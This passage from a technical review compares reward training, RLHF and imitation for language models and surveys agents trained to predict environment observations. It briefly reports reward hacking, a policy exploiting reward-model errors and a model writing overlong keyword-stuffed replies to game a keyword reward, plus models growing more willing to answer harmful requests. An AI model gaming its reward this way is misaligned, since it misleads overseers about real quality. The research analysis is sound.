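$$r_{\text{ver}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(y)\equiv a(x)],$$

which equals 1 if the final answer in the response matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. A clear explanation earns no more than a muddled one that ends in the same number.

Nobody can write down the one right answer to "Could you recommend some affordable accommodations in Hong Kong?", which was one of Yin and colleagues' chat prompts. For such requests, developers collect people's preferences between responses and train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to give higher scores to responses that people prefer. The language model then learns to maximise

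$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes moving away from the original policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model scores the whole response without a known correct answer, but it only estimates what people would prefer, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors.

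Both methods compete with imitation, which researchers in this field call supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Imitation makes each token of an example response more probable by reducing

$$-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

### Reward against imitation

Much of the debate started with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that handles text and images, on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed street directions, using compass actions such as "north" in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

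One copy of the model learned from rewards and another from imitation, using the same amount of compute. Both started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some imitation training. The table shows results on the text-only versions of the tasks under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card games solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
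| Correct navigation steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The pattern was the same when the pictures changed. After practising on routes in New York, the reward-trained model completed 77.8% of routes in other cities, up from 16.7%, while the imitation-trained model's completion rate fell to 11.1%.

Without the initial imitation, every run of reward training failed because the model's responses to the card game were so long and disorganised that the checker could not find an answer to reward. These were failures to learn the game rather than to transfer the skill. As with Klissarov and colleagues' teacher, much of the transfer depended on the chance to revise an answer after the checker commented on it. Reward training raised the score under the new rule by 6.0 percentage points with up to ten checks per game, but by only 0.5 with a single check.

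*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for imitation's failures. Models that imitated examples with one fixed instruction template kept responding as if the instructions meant what they had in training. When the examples included varied instructions and worked reasoning, imitation matched or beat reward training on the paper's benchmarks. Aissi and colleagues had found the same dependence on a single prompt format in agents trained with rewards, so neither training signal seems to be the sole cause.

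Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer to less closely related tasks, including some that had little to do with mathematics. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics examples. One version received rewards for correct answers, and another learned to imitate a larger model's correct worked solutions.

| Test | Original model | Imitation | Reward |
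|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The two versions learned mathematics about equally well, so the differences lower in the table concern transfer. Huan and colleagues summarised them in a transferability index. For each test $b$ in a group, they took the relative gain $(R_b^{\text{model}}-R_b^{\text{base}})/R_b^{\text{base}}$, averaged these gains over the group, and divided by the average for mathematics:

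$$\mathrm{TI}=100\times\frac{\Delta R_{\text{group}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

On the four tests that need little reasoning, the index was +29.3 for reward training and −41.2 for imitation training. Relative gains give great weight to tests on which the original model did badly. CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, accounts for almost nine tenths of the positive result. The instruction-following score rose by less than one point, so the mathematics reward is better described as preserving this skill than improving it.

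Huan and colleagues also asked for a resignation email and compared how the original and trained models ranked each token of the reply. The rank differed for 14 tokens after reward training and 158 after imitation. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which suit solving a difficult equation better than writing this kind of email. The reward-trained model was trained on its own responses, and its writing stayed much closer to the original model's.

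### Gains that stayed near the training tasks

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a less favourable conclusion about reward. They compared 18 published reward-trained models with the same models before that training. On average, a model's scores rose by 2.9 points on the kinds of task used in its reward training and fell by 3.2 points on other kinds. Results varied widely between models. In one family of programming models, the 7-billion-parameter version lost 23 points outside its training area, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 24.

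Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy in mathematics, one in programming, and one in subjects that depend on broad knowledge. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. It got better at programming but worse at a group of tests that included legal, medical and financial questions. The gap between mathematics and everything else widened during training and then levelled off. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge tests, even though these were close to its training tasks. In a further run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, however, mathematics training raised the other scores by 1.4 points.

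Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found that some subjects benefit more than others from training in a different area. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from one of six areas. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training problems came from another area. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predictions of a program's output improved mainly with practice on problems of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models' original training text contained a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so rewards for almost any kind of problem could bring out those skills.

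Their measurements of pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, fit this explanation. On competition mathematics, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with a reward-trained version when each had 64 attempts per problem. On a logic puzzle that the training text probably seldom included, the reward-trained models stayed ahead, as if they had learned something new.

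Training on only the harder mathematics problems, instead of the full range, raised one competition score from 52.1 to 58.4 but lowered the score on a fairly easy programming test from 82.3 to 73.1. Training on a mixture of all six areas did about as well in each area as specialised training, or better.

These four studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Chu and colleagues and Huan and colleagues compared reward with imitation, whereas Hu and colleagues compared it with no further training. Reward can do less damage than imitation and still lower some scores. The starting models also differed. Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues began with models that had learned only from their original training text. Such models often ramble or ignore the requested format, so any training that teaches them to answer properly can raise many scores. Hu and colleagues chose published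 models that could already follow basic instructions before reward training, which left less to gain. The tests differed too, and planning and programming are closer to mathematics than legal knowledge is.

### Longer and larger imitation

Two studies from 2026 show that the comparisons had also put imitation at a disadvantage. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model as Huan and colleagues on about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions. After one pass, they too found that instruction-following had got worse. Over eight passes, however, most scores outside mathematics dipped, then recovered and ended higher than they started. IFEval rose from 64.2% to 68.9%, and programming from 37.5% to 55.1%.

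The recovery depended on the model and the training examples. InternLM2.5-20B ended with a lower IFEval score than it began with, and Qwen3-14B-Base scored 52.8% after training on poorer solutions. Training on long worked reasoning also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Even when models learn by imitation, the training that helps most with mathematics may not be the best for conversation. When Ren and colleagues removed the long reasoning and kept only the short final explanations, the model improved much less at mathematics but did best on AlpacaEval's everyday requests.

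Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined the effect of the number of training examples. In reward training, a model usually makes several attempts at each problem (eight in this study), while imitation training often uses one correct solution. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained to imitate one solution per problem, did worse than its reward-trained counterpart on reasoning tests outside mathematics. When trained on about 138,000 attempts, as many as the reward-trained model had made, it did equally well. These included attempts with wrong final answers, which may still contain useful steps. Larger sets also covered more of the rarer ways to solve a problem.

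Training on the best imitation set led to better results than reward training, but 90% of that set came from a model that had already learned by reward. Reward had therefore helped to produce the good examples, even if copying them was enough to pass on the skill. For models that handle images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) similarly proposes filtering the examples to close the gap between imitation and reward training.

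### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

The effects of reward and imitation depend on the material used in training, but comparisons of verifiable rewards with RLHF usually change both the reward and the material. Training with verifiable rewards uses mathematics problems and a checker, while RLHF uses chat prompts and a reward model. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the source of reward separately. They trained copies of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm, 15 passes through 5,000 prompts, and no penalty for moving away from the original policy.

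The prompts came from three collections: competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects, and open-ended chat. The verifier used a rule for mathematics and a small model to compare final answers for the web questions. All runs with a reward model used the same one. Yin and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 230,000 web questions with a verifier, and two copies that learned by imitation from 5,000 examples.

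AlpacaEval contains 805 requests. A language model judges whether each response is better than GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rate is corrected for response length. HumanEval tests programming.

| Training prompts or examples | Signal | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
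| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |
| 230,000 web questions | Verifier | 77.0% | 85.4% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics solutions | Imitation | 65.8% | 62.2% | 5.2% |
| Conversations | Imitation | 46.2% | 64.6% | 2.6% |

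Chat training and mathematics training scored within 0.6 points of each other on MATH500, a difference of three problems out of 500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts, or about 220, concerned mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training helped slightly more on the hardest competition problems, raising the average score from 7.7% to 14.3%, while chat training raised it to 11.7%.

AlpacaEval scores differ by 31.3 points between mathematics with a verifier and chat with a reward model. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the mathematics prompts accounts for only 4.4 of these points, and then replacing the prompts accounts for the other 26.9. But the effect of each change depends on the other. The reward model added more on the web questions, 12.7 points, because they leave more room for good and bad explanations than prompts that ask for a number in a box.

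General-Reasoner-4B was trained on 46 times as many prompts of the same kind as the other models, but it still won only about 30% of comparisons. This only suggests that more prompts don't help, since its developers used a different training procedure, but it fits the rest of the table. A verifier that compares final answers never rewards a helpful tone or a well-chosen example, however many questions it checks.

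### A checker for open-ended answers

Yin and colleagues conclude that large gains in conversation require a reward model. Their experiment could not fully establish this, because it included no run that combined chat prompts with a verifier. Chat prompts have no known answer for a verifier to check against.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, found a way to check responses to such prompts by rule. They started from good reference responses and had a language model list the key points of each, with a few keywords for every point. A program then compared the keywords in the reference, $K_z$, with those in a new response, $K_y$. The reward for content was the average over the $M$ key points of

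$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of }K_z^m\text{ and }K_y^m}{\max\big(|K_z^m|,|K_y^m|\big)}.$$

If the reference mentions "passport, visa, insurance" and the response mentions "passport, insurance", the longest sequence they share in the same order has two words, so the score for that point is 2/3. The order and the denominator both matter, because when the researchers only counted the share of keywords present, the model learned to write extremely long responses that mentioned as many keywords as possible. Other short programs checked style, such as length and formatting.

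They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on 10,000 prompts at a time and averaged the results over five open-ended tests and six mathematics tests.

| Training | Open-ended tests | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 9.6 | 46.1 |
| Mathematics prompts, correct answers | 22.6 | 51.9 |
| Mathematics prompts, keyword and style checks | 25.3 | 51.1 |
| Open-ended prompts, keyword and style checks | 31.1 | 49.8 |

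With open-ended prompts, an ordinary reward model gave an open-ended average of 28.8, slightly lower than with the checks. So rules can improve conversation too, if they measure more than a final answer and the prompts call for conversation. As in Yin and colleagues' experiment, changing the reward on mathematics prompts helped less than changing the prompts.

Jiang and colleagues' results also show that imitation can work. Their model scored 26.7 on the open-ended tests after imitating 10,000 reference responses, and 30.5 after imitating 100,000. In Yin and colleagues' table, imitation did worse than every reward-trained version on almost all tests, and imitating conversations even lowered the AlpacaEval score. This counts against the idea that reward in itself makes skills narrow, but the weak imitation results may be due in large part to the particular examples Yin and colleagues used.

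### Skills the model already had

Oddly, training a model on mathematics with a verifier raised its win rate in conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%. This is probably partly because the original model often failed to finish its responses. On another test of open-ended requests, a quarter of its responses ran on until they hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. A model that has learned to give an answer and stop will win more often, even if it has learned nothing else about conversation.

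Training on mathematics greatly improved Qwen's conversation, but this seems to have been mostly a one-off gain from learning to respond properly. Yin and colleagues' runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, support this reading. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval win rate only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while training on chat with a reward model raised it to 35.1%.

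The near-tie in mathematics also needs caution. Yin and colleagues analysed the mistakes and found that the trained Qwen models made fewer errors of reasoning, so the improvement did not come only from putting answers in the right format. But it came very early. After a single pass through the chat prompts, the model already scored 77.2% on MATH500, while its AlpacaEval win rate was still 7.9%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that the same base model also improved rapidly on MATH500 when its rewards came from logic, puzzles or science. Chat prompts may therefore be no better than many other prompts at bringing out mathematics that this model had already learned. The Llama model had less mathematics to bring out, and it gained only 3 to 4 points on MATH500 from either mathematics or chat.

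The mathematical skill may also come from the reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the model it trained, and learned from a large collection of preferences. Yin and colleagues note that it may encode some aspects of correctness and sound reasoning. If so, the chat-trained model did receive some feedback on its logic, and the figure of 5,000 prompts doesn't include the human judgements used to train the reward model. Training with smaller reward models from the same family, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, produced about the same mathematics scores and AlpacaEval win rates of about 54%.

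### What the judges measure

An AlpacaEval score measures transfer for the mathematics-trained model, but for the chat-trained model it is closer to a test on new instances of a familiar task. The chat-trained model's training prompts were also everyday requests, and its reward model, like the AlpacaEval judge, estimates which response is better. If the reward model and the judge favour the same superficial features, training will raise the score without making the responses more useful.

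Yin and colleagues' chat-trained model kept its advantage in conversation after corrections for length and formatting. On the second conversation test, it won 77.0% of comparisons after such a correction, against 62.8% for the mathematics-trained model. Length was an obvious possible explanation because the chat-trained model wrote a median of 729 tokens per AlpacaEval response, compared with about 440 after training with a verifier. Jiang and colleagues also saw their model's responses stay long under a reward model.

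Chat training with the reward model scored higher than mathematics training with a verifier under both judges, but the size of the advantage depended on the judge. Yin and colleagues' main judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, gave a gap of 31 points in AlpacaEval win rate. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same responses, the win rates fell to 21.9% for chat and 8.9% for mathematics, a gap of 13 points. No people judged the responses. Each request received only one reply, so the scores are weak evidence of how either model would handle a longer exchange.

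The ranking was the same for Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 35.6% on AlpacaEval after training on mathematics with a verifier and 63.6% after training on chat with the reward model. All the models in the study are small by current standards, and the researchers repeated only one training run. The two runs differed by up to 4 points on one science test and by about 2 points or less on the other tests. This variation could account for small differences in the table, but not for the large ones in conversation.

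When developers use both kinds of reward, the order matters. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics first and chat second gave its best MATH500 score, 83.2%, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 48.8%. When chat came first, the mathematics stage lowered the win rate from 61.2% to 52.2%. Replacing that mathematics stage with varied web questions, also scored by a verifier, left the win rate almost unchanged at 60.4%.

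## Training agents to predict the result of their actions

Checkers and reward models score a response once it is complete. An agent that takes 30 steps in a simulated kitchen also gets a reply from the environment after each step, but a task reward does not directly use those replies. Since 2025, several groups have trained language-model agents to predict them. These agents usually complete more tasks than agents trained by imitation or task reward alone, and two groups found gains in environments not used in training. However, when Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the true replies with wrong ones in one of these methods, most of the improvement remained (*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*).

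### Three ways to train on the next observation

An agent that opens the microwave in ALFWorld, the text environment of household tasks, might read that the microwave is now open and has an egg in it. Let $h$ be the task and everything that has happened so far, $a$ the agent's action and $o'$ the text that comes back. A language model can learn to predict this text as it learned to predict any other, by reducing

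$$-\log p_\theta(o'\mid h,a).$$

The same network predicts results and chooses actions, so learning to predict changes how the agent acts. Dynalang's policy was trained on experience simulated by its world model, but most of these agents never use their predictions to simulate anything. As in Weston's forward prediction, the prediction task is used only to train the network.

Developers have used the next observation in three ways:

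- As a warm-up. The model learns to predict observations first, and then learns to act through imitation or task reward.
- As an added loss during reward training. *ECHO* (2026) does this for agents that work on a command line, by training them on the terminal's output alongside the usual reward update. With everything else the same, this raised success on every benchmark for all three starting models.
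- As a reward. The model writes down what it expects to happen and earns a reward if it is close enough to what did happen. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) measures closeness with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so a correct prediction in different words still counts. Combined with task rewards, this method beat task rewards alone by 6.9 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ²-Bench.

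### Trying the actions an expert did not take

An agent that learns by copying an expert never finds out what a wrong click does. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the agent find this out without giving it any reward. The study, which Weston also worked on, first appeared in October 2025.

The researchers began with recordings of an expert. For each situation in a recording, the model proposed several alternatives to the expert's action, and the researchers carried out each one and saved the result. On a flight-booking site, for example, entering an invalid date produces an error message. The new examples can outnumber the expert's by up to ten to one.

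In the first of their two methods, implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the results of both its own actions and the expert's before it learns to imitate the expert. In the second, self-reflection, the model sees the expert's action, one of its own alternatives and the result of each, and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. It then trains on producing the explanation followed by the expert's action. In an online shop, the explanation might be that a $30 red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget while a $15 blue one fits it. Self-reflection uses the results to make better examples for imitation, but does not train the model to predict anything about the environment.

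Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments. Both methods beat plain imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment, with the same number of training steps. Implicit world modelling helped most in the online shop WebShop, where it raised the smallest model's success rate from 41.8% to 60.2%. Self-reflection helped most with planning trips under several constraints, where it raised the largest model's success rate from 17.2% to 32.2%.

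Three of the environments also had tests that differed from the training tasks. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. In BFCLv3, which tests the use of software functions, the unfamiliar tasks leave out a function or some needed information, or add a lot of text.

| Test | Imitation | Implicit world modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar kind | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
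| ALFWorld, unfamiliar | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| BFCLv3, familiar kind | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| BFCLv3, unfamiliar | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA, familiar kind | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| SearchQA, unfamiliar | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

The ALFWorld result is the best evidence of transfer. On unfamiliar tasks, the imitating agent lost 17 points, while the agent that first learned to predict lost only 8. The evidence from the other two models is weaker. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the benefit of prediction grew from 4.7 points on familiar tasks to 6.2 on unfamiliar ones, but for the smallest Llama model it shrank from 5.5 to 3.1. The paper says that scores fell on all unfamiliar tasks, but its SearchQA scores rose, probably because those questions were easier. All of these tests used the same environments as training.

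In ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, Zhang and colleagues then gave every version the same amount of reward training. Agents that had prepared by learning from the outcomes of their own actions finished ahead of those that had only imitated, and agents with no preparation did worst.

Some of their comparisons suggest that the results of actions matter. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or results, training on the explanations lowered WebShop success from 47.3% to 25.0%. Training the model only to prefer the expert's action over its own alternatives gave 53.1%, below the 58.6% from implicit world modelling. Neither comparison shows whether the results the model learned to predict had to be the real ones.

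### Prediction during reward training

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) added a prediction loss to reward training and checked whether the results had to be true.

They first had to deal with text that nobody could predict, such as product numbers and random strings. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the usual loss, $-\log p$, pushes on that token's score with a strength of $1-p$. The push is therefore strongest for the least predictable tokens. Lu and colleagues used $1-p$ as the loss instead, which pushes with a strength of $p(1-p)$. For a token with a probability of 0.01, this reduces the push from 0.99 to about 0.01. They also skipped tokens that already had a probability above 0.2, and gave prediction less weight as the agent became more successful:

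$$\lambda=1-\frac{\text{average reward}}{\text{highest possible reward}}.$$

The table shows the success rates of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With the usual prediction loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| With the adjusted loss | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Adjusted loss, results shuffled between actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
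| Adjusted loss, random tokens as results | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The usual loss lowered performance overall, while the adjusted loss raised it by about 8 points in each environment. Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers paired actions with the wrong results, so in this experiment most of the benefit depended on true results. The gain was smaller for a model with 7 billion parameters, which improved by 3 points in ALFWorld and 4 in WebShop.

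Prediction helped most where training on reward alone had failed. In WebShop, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters hardly ever earned a reward. It succeeded 4.0% of the time after training on reward alone, and 62.2% with prediction added. This result shows that prediction can help a model learn a task it otherwise fails to learn, but it isn't evidence that the learned skills transfer to new tasks.

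To test transfer, Lu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only in ALFWorld. Adding prediction to reward training raised its success rate from 66.7% to 76.3% in ALFWorld surroundings it had not seen, and from 5.7% to 10.8% in WebShop, an entirely different environment. The untrained model succeeded 5.2% of the time in WebShop, so reward training alone had hardly carried over. Even with prediction, the success rate was far below the 60.6% that reward training in WebShop achieved. Average scores in WebShop give a stronger hint of transfer. The untrained model scored 23.1 out of 100. Reward training in ALFWorld lowered this to 13.2, while reward and prediction together raised it to 44.8.

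### Learning to simulate a computer

Alibaba's Qwen Team tested transfer more widely in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). The team trained models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict how seven kinds of environment respond, including command lines, search engines, software projects and phones.

In one experiment, the team rewarded a model with 35 billion parameters for accurately predicting the results of actions. The model saw an interaction up to the latest action, reasoned about it, and wrote what the action would return. It did not use any tools or carry out any tasks during this training. The team then tested it as an agent, with no further training.

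| Benchmark | Same kind of environment in prediction training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Yes | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Yes | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch, share of items found and correct (F1) | Yes | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | No | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | No | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 | No | 62.3 | 71.3 |

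The gains of 9 to 11 points on the last three benchmarks are large compared with the roughly 3 points that Xi and colleagues' agents gained on average outside their training environments. But the studies used very different models, and BFCL's function calls are closer to the training than they appear in the table, because one of the seven training environments consisted of replies to tool calls.

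The Qwen Team attributes the gains to better predictions. When the agent's reasoning on Terminal-Bench included a prediction of what a command would do, the prediction was right 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% afterwards. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, and the mail server rejected the list's address. The original model predicted that a routing rule would fix this, and kept adjusting such rules until it ran out of time. The trained model predicted that the server would reject the address before applying the routing rules, so it corrected the list of valid addresses.

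The example is persuasive, but the team compared the trained model only with the same model before training. Reward training can change many things, such as how long a model reasons and how reliably it follows a format. The model may also have had some of its forecasting ability before training. When the team rewarded only predictions about command lines, predictions about search results, software projects and other tools also improved, and the gains appeared within the first ten training steps.

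The team also used its largest model as a simulator in which other agents could practise. In one experiment, the simulated search engines returned invented facts so that an agent could not answer from memory. Training a 35-billion-parameter agent with rewards in these simulations raised its score on WideSearch, which uses real searches, from 34.0 to 50.3.

### What is worth predicting

A web page contains far more than an agent needs for its next decision, and learning to predict all of it can distract the agent. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this when they used implicit world modelling as a warm-up for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then trained it to imitate only 32 recorded episodes. The warm-up lowered success in ALFWorld from 12.0% to 3.1%. After reward training, however, the model with the warm-up did slightly better, at 76.8% compared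 with 74.0% without it.

In their own method, the agent writes down three beliefs about the environment and three questions it cannot answer before it takes each action. A search through recorded episodes finds relevant evidence, and a larger model uses it to write a short account that corrects the beliefs and answers the questions. The agent then learns to produce this account. With this warm-up, success in ALFWorld was 24.7% after imitation and 83.1% after reward training. The method kept its advantage over predicting observations when a 7-billion-parameter agent wrote the accounts itself, so the advantage did not depend on a larger model.

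In a further test on a mixture of four environments, the average success rate was 61.1% with imitation alone, 59.6% when observation prediction came first, and 69.3% with Cai and colleagues' method. The training included all four environments, so these results do not measure transfer to new ones.

*Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prediction loss but applies it only to selected parts of each observation. For each sentence in a document the agent has retrieved, the method measures how probable the agent's actual next response would be if the agent had read only that sentence. The agent learns to predict only the sentences that score well above average. On questions that need several searches, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 18.9% correctly after training on reward alone, 17.7% when it also learned to predict whole observations, as in *ECHO*, and 22.1%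 when it learned to predict only the selected sentences. The agent was not trained on five of the seven question sets, but it used the same search tool for all of them.

These results fit Nguyen and Lee's finding that their game-playing agent generalised better when it no longer had to reconstruct everything it saw.

### True results, wrong results and coin flips

An agent that improves after learning to predict may have learned how its environment works or benefited from something else about the extra training. Che and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations, using the third kind of prediction training, in which the model earns a reward for predictions that match the observation.

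They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 20,000 recorded steps from ALFWorld. For each step, the model read the task, the history, the current observation and the action. It reasoned about the action's effect, wrote the observation it expected, and did this eight times. The researchers trained three copies, which differed only in how they earned rewards:

- With true targets, an attempt earned 1 if its embedding was close enough to that of the real next observation, and 0 otherwise.
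- With mismatched targets, the researchers shuffled the observations, so that each step had one that belonged to a different step. An attempt earned 1 for matching this wrong observation.
- With random rewards, the computer flipped a coin for every attempt and ignored what the model had written.

The starting model, the prompts, the number of training steps and all other settings were the same. None of the copies received a reward for completing a task.

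The researchers then had each copy carry out household tasks, with 64 attempts at every task. They report pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@64, the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts. In general, if $c$ of the 64 attempts at a task succeed, its pass@k is

$$1-\binom{64-c}{k}\Big/\binom{64}{k},$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the 64 all failed.

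The two measures can differ greatly. An agent that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others scores 30% on both, while an agent with a 10% chance of solving each task scores 10% on pass@1 and almost 100% on pass@64. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably an agent solves the tasks, and pass@64 measures how many it can solve at least once in 64 attempts.

In the first test, the agent received a list of valid actions at every step. In the second, it received only the types of command and had to write each command itself. The table also shows how often each copy correctly predicted an action's effect, as judged by another language model, and how much time the copy spent in loops, repeating the same actions with the same results.

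| Training | Correct predictions | Pass@1 with list | Pass@64 with list | Steps in loops with list | Pass@1 without list | Pass@64 without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 24.7% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| True targets | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 3.3% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 2.1% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

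With the list, training on true targets raised pass@1 by 25.8 points. Training on mismatched targets produced 89% of that gain, even though it made the model's predictions much worse, and training on coin flips produced 73%. The copy trained on coin flips scored highest on pass@64. Without the list, the copy trained on true targets scored lowest of the three on both measures.

The untrained agent could improve a great deal without understanding kitchens any better. Even with the list, 63% of its steps produced no action that the environment could carry out. All three kinds of training cut this to between 14% and 20%. Without the list, 98% of steps failed in this way before training. After training, 65% failed with true targets, 50% with mismatched targets and 56% with random rewards. The copy trained on true targets was the best of the three at predicting the effects of actions but the worst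 at writing commands that worked.

Che and colleagues also looked at how the agents reasoned. When they had no list, all the trained copies mentioned objects more often than the untrained model did, counting only objects they had already seen. The trained copies also compared actions or revised their choices more often. One copy trained on mismatched targets had to heat an apple. It wrongly predicted that the microwave would not work, considered the stove, and then tried the microwave "just in case", which worked.

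The same comparison in ScienceWorld, a text environment of simple scientific experiments, gave similar results. Training with true targets raised the share of correct predictions from 37% to 72%, while training with mismatched targets reduced it to 10%. Pass@64 was 9.5% without training, 11.5% with true targets, 14.5% with mismatched targets and 16.0% with random rewards. Looping fell much less here, from 48% of steps to between 39% and 46%.

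They tested a second training method in ALFWorld, self-distillation. A frozen copy of the model receives the next observation and acts as a teacher, and the copy in training learns to give each token of its prediction the same probability as the teacher. With the list, pass@1 was 29.3% when the teacher received the true observation and 26.7% when it received a mismatched one.

Che and colleagues conclude that the gains from this kind of training cannot come only from better prediction. They think true observations mainly make a single attempt more likely to succeed, while the training process itself widens the range of tasks an agent can solve. They then tried random rewards on VisualWebArena, where an agent works with screenshots of websites and true targets would require another model to describe each page. This raised pass@64 from 34.8% to 39.8%, which the paper reports as a 14.3% improvement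 relative to the starting score.

### How coin flips can improve a model

A coin flip says nothing about the response it rewards. If the reward $r$ is independent of the response $y$ and averages $b$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}[r-b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=0,$$

so the expected update is zero. Yet models from the Qwen2.5 family, to which Che and colleagues' model belongs, had improved under random rewards before. Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on a newer mathematics competition.

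One of the survey's three competing explanations concerns clipping, a standard limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a probability of 50% can rise to 60%. Clipping may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of computer code.

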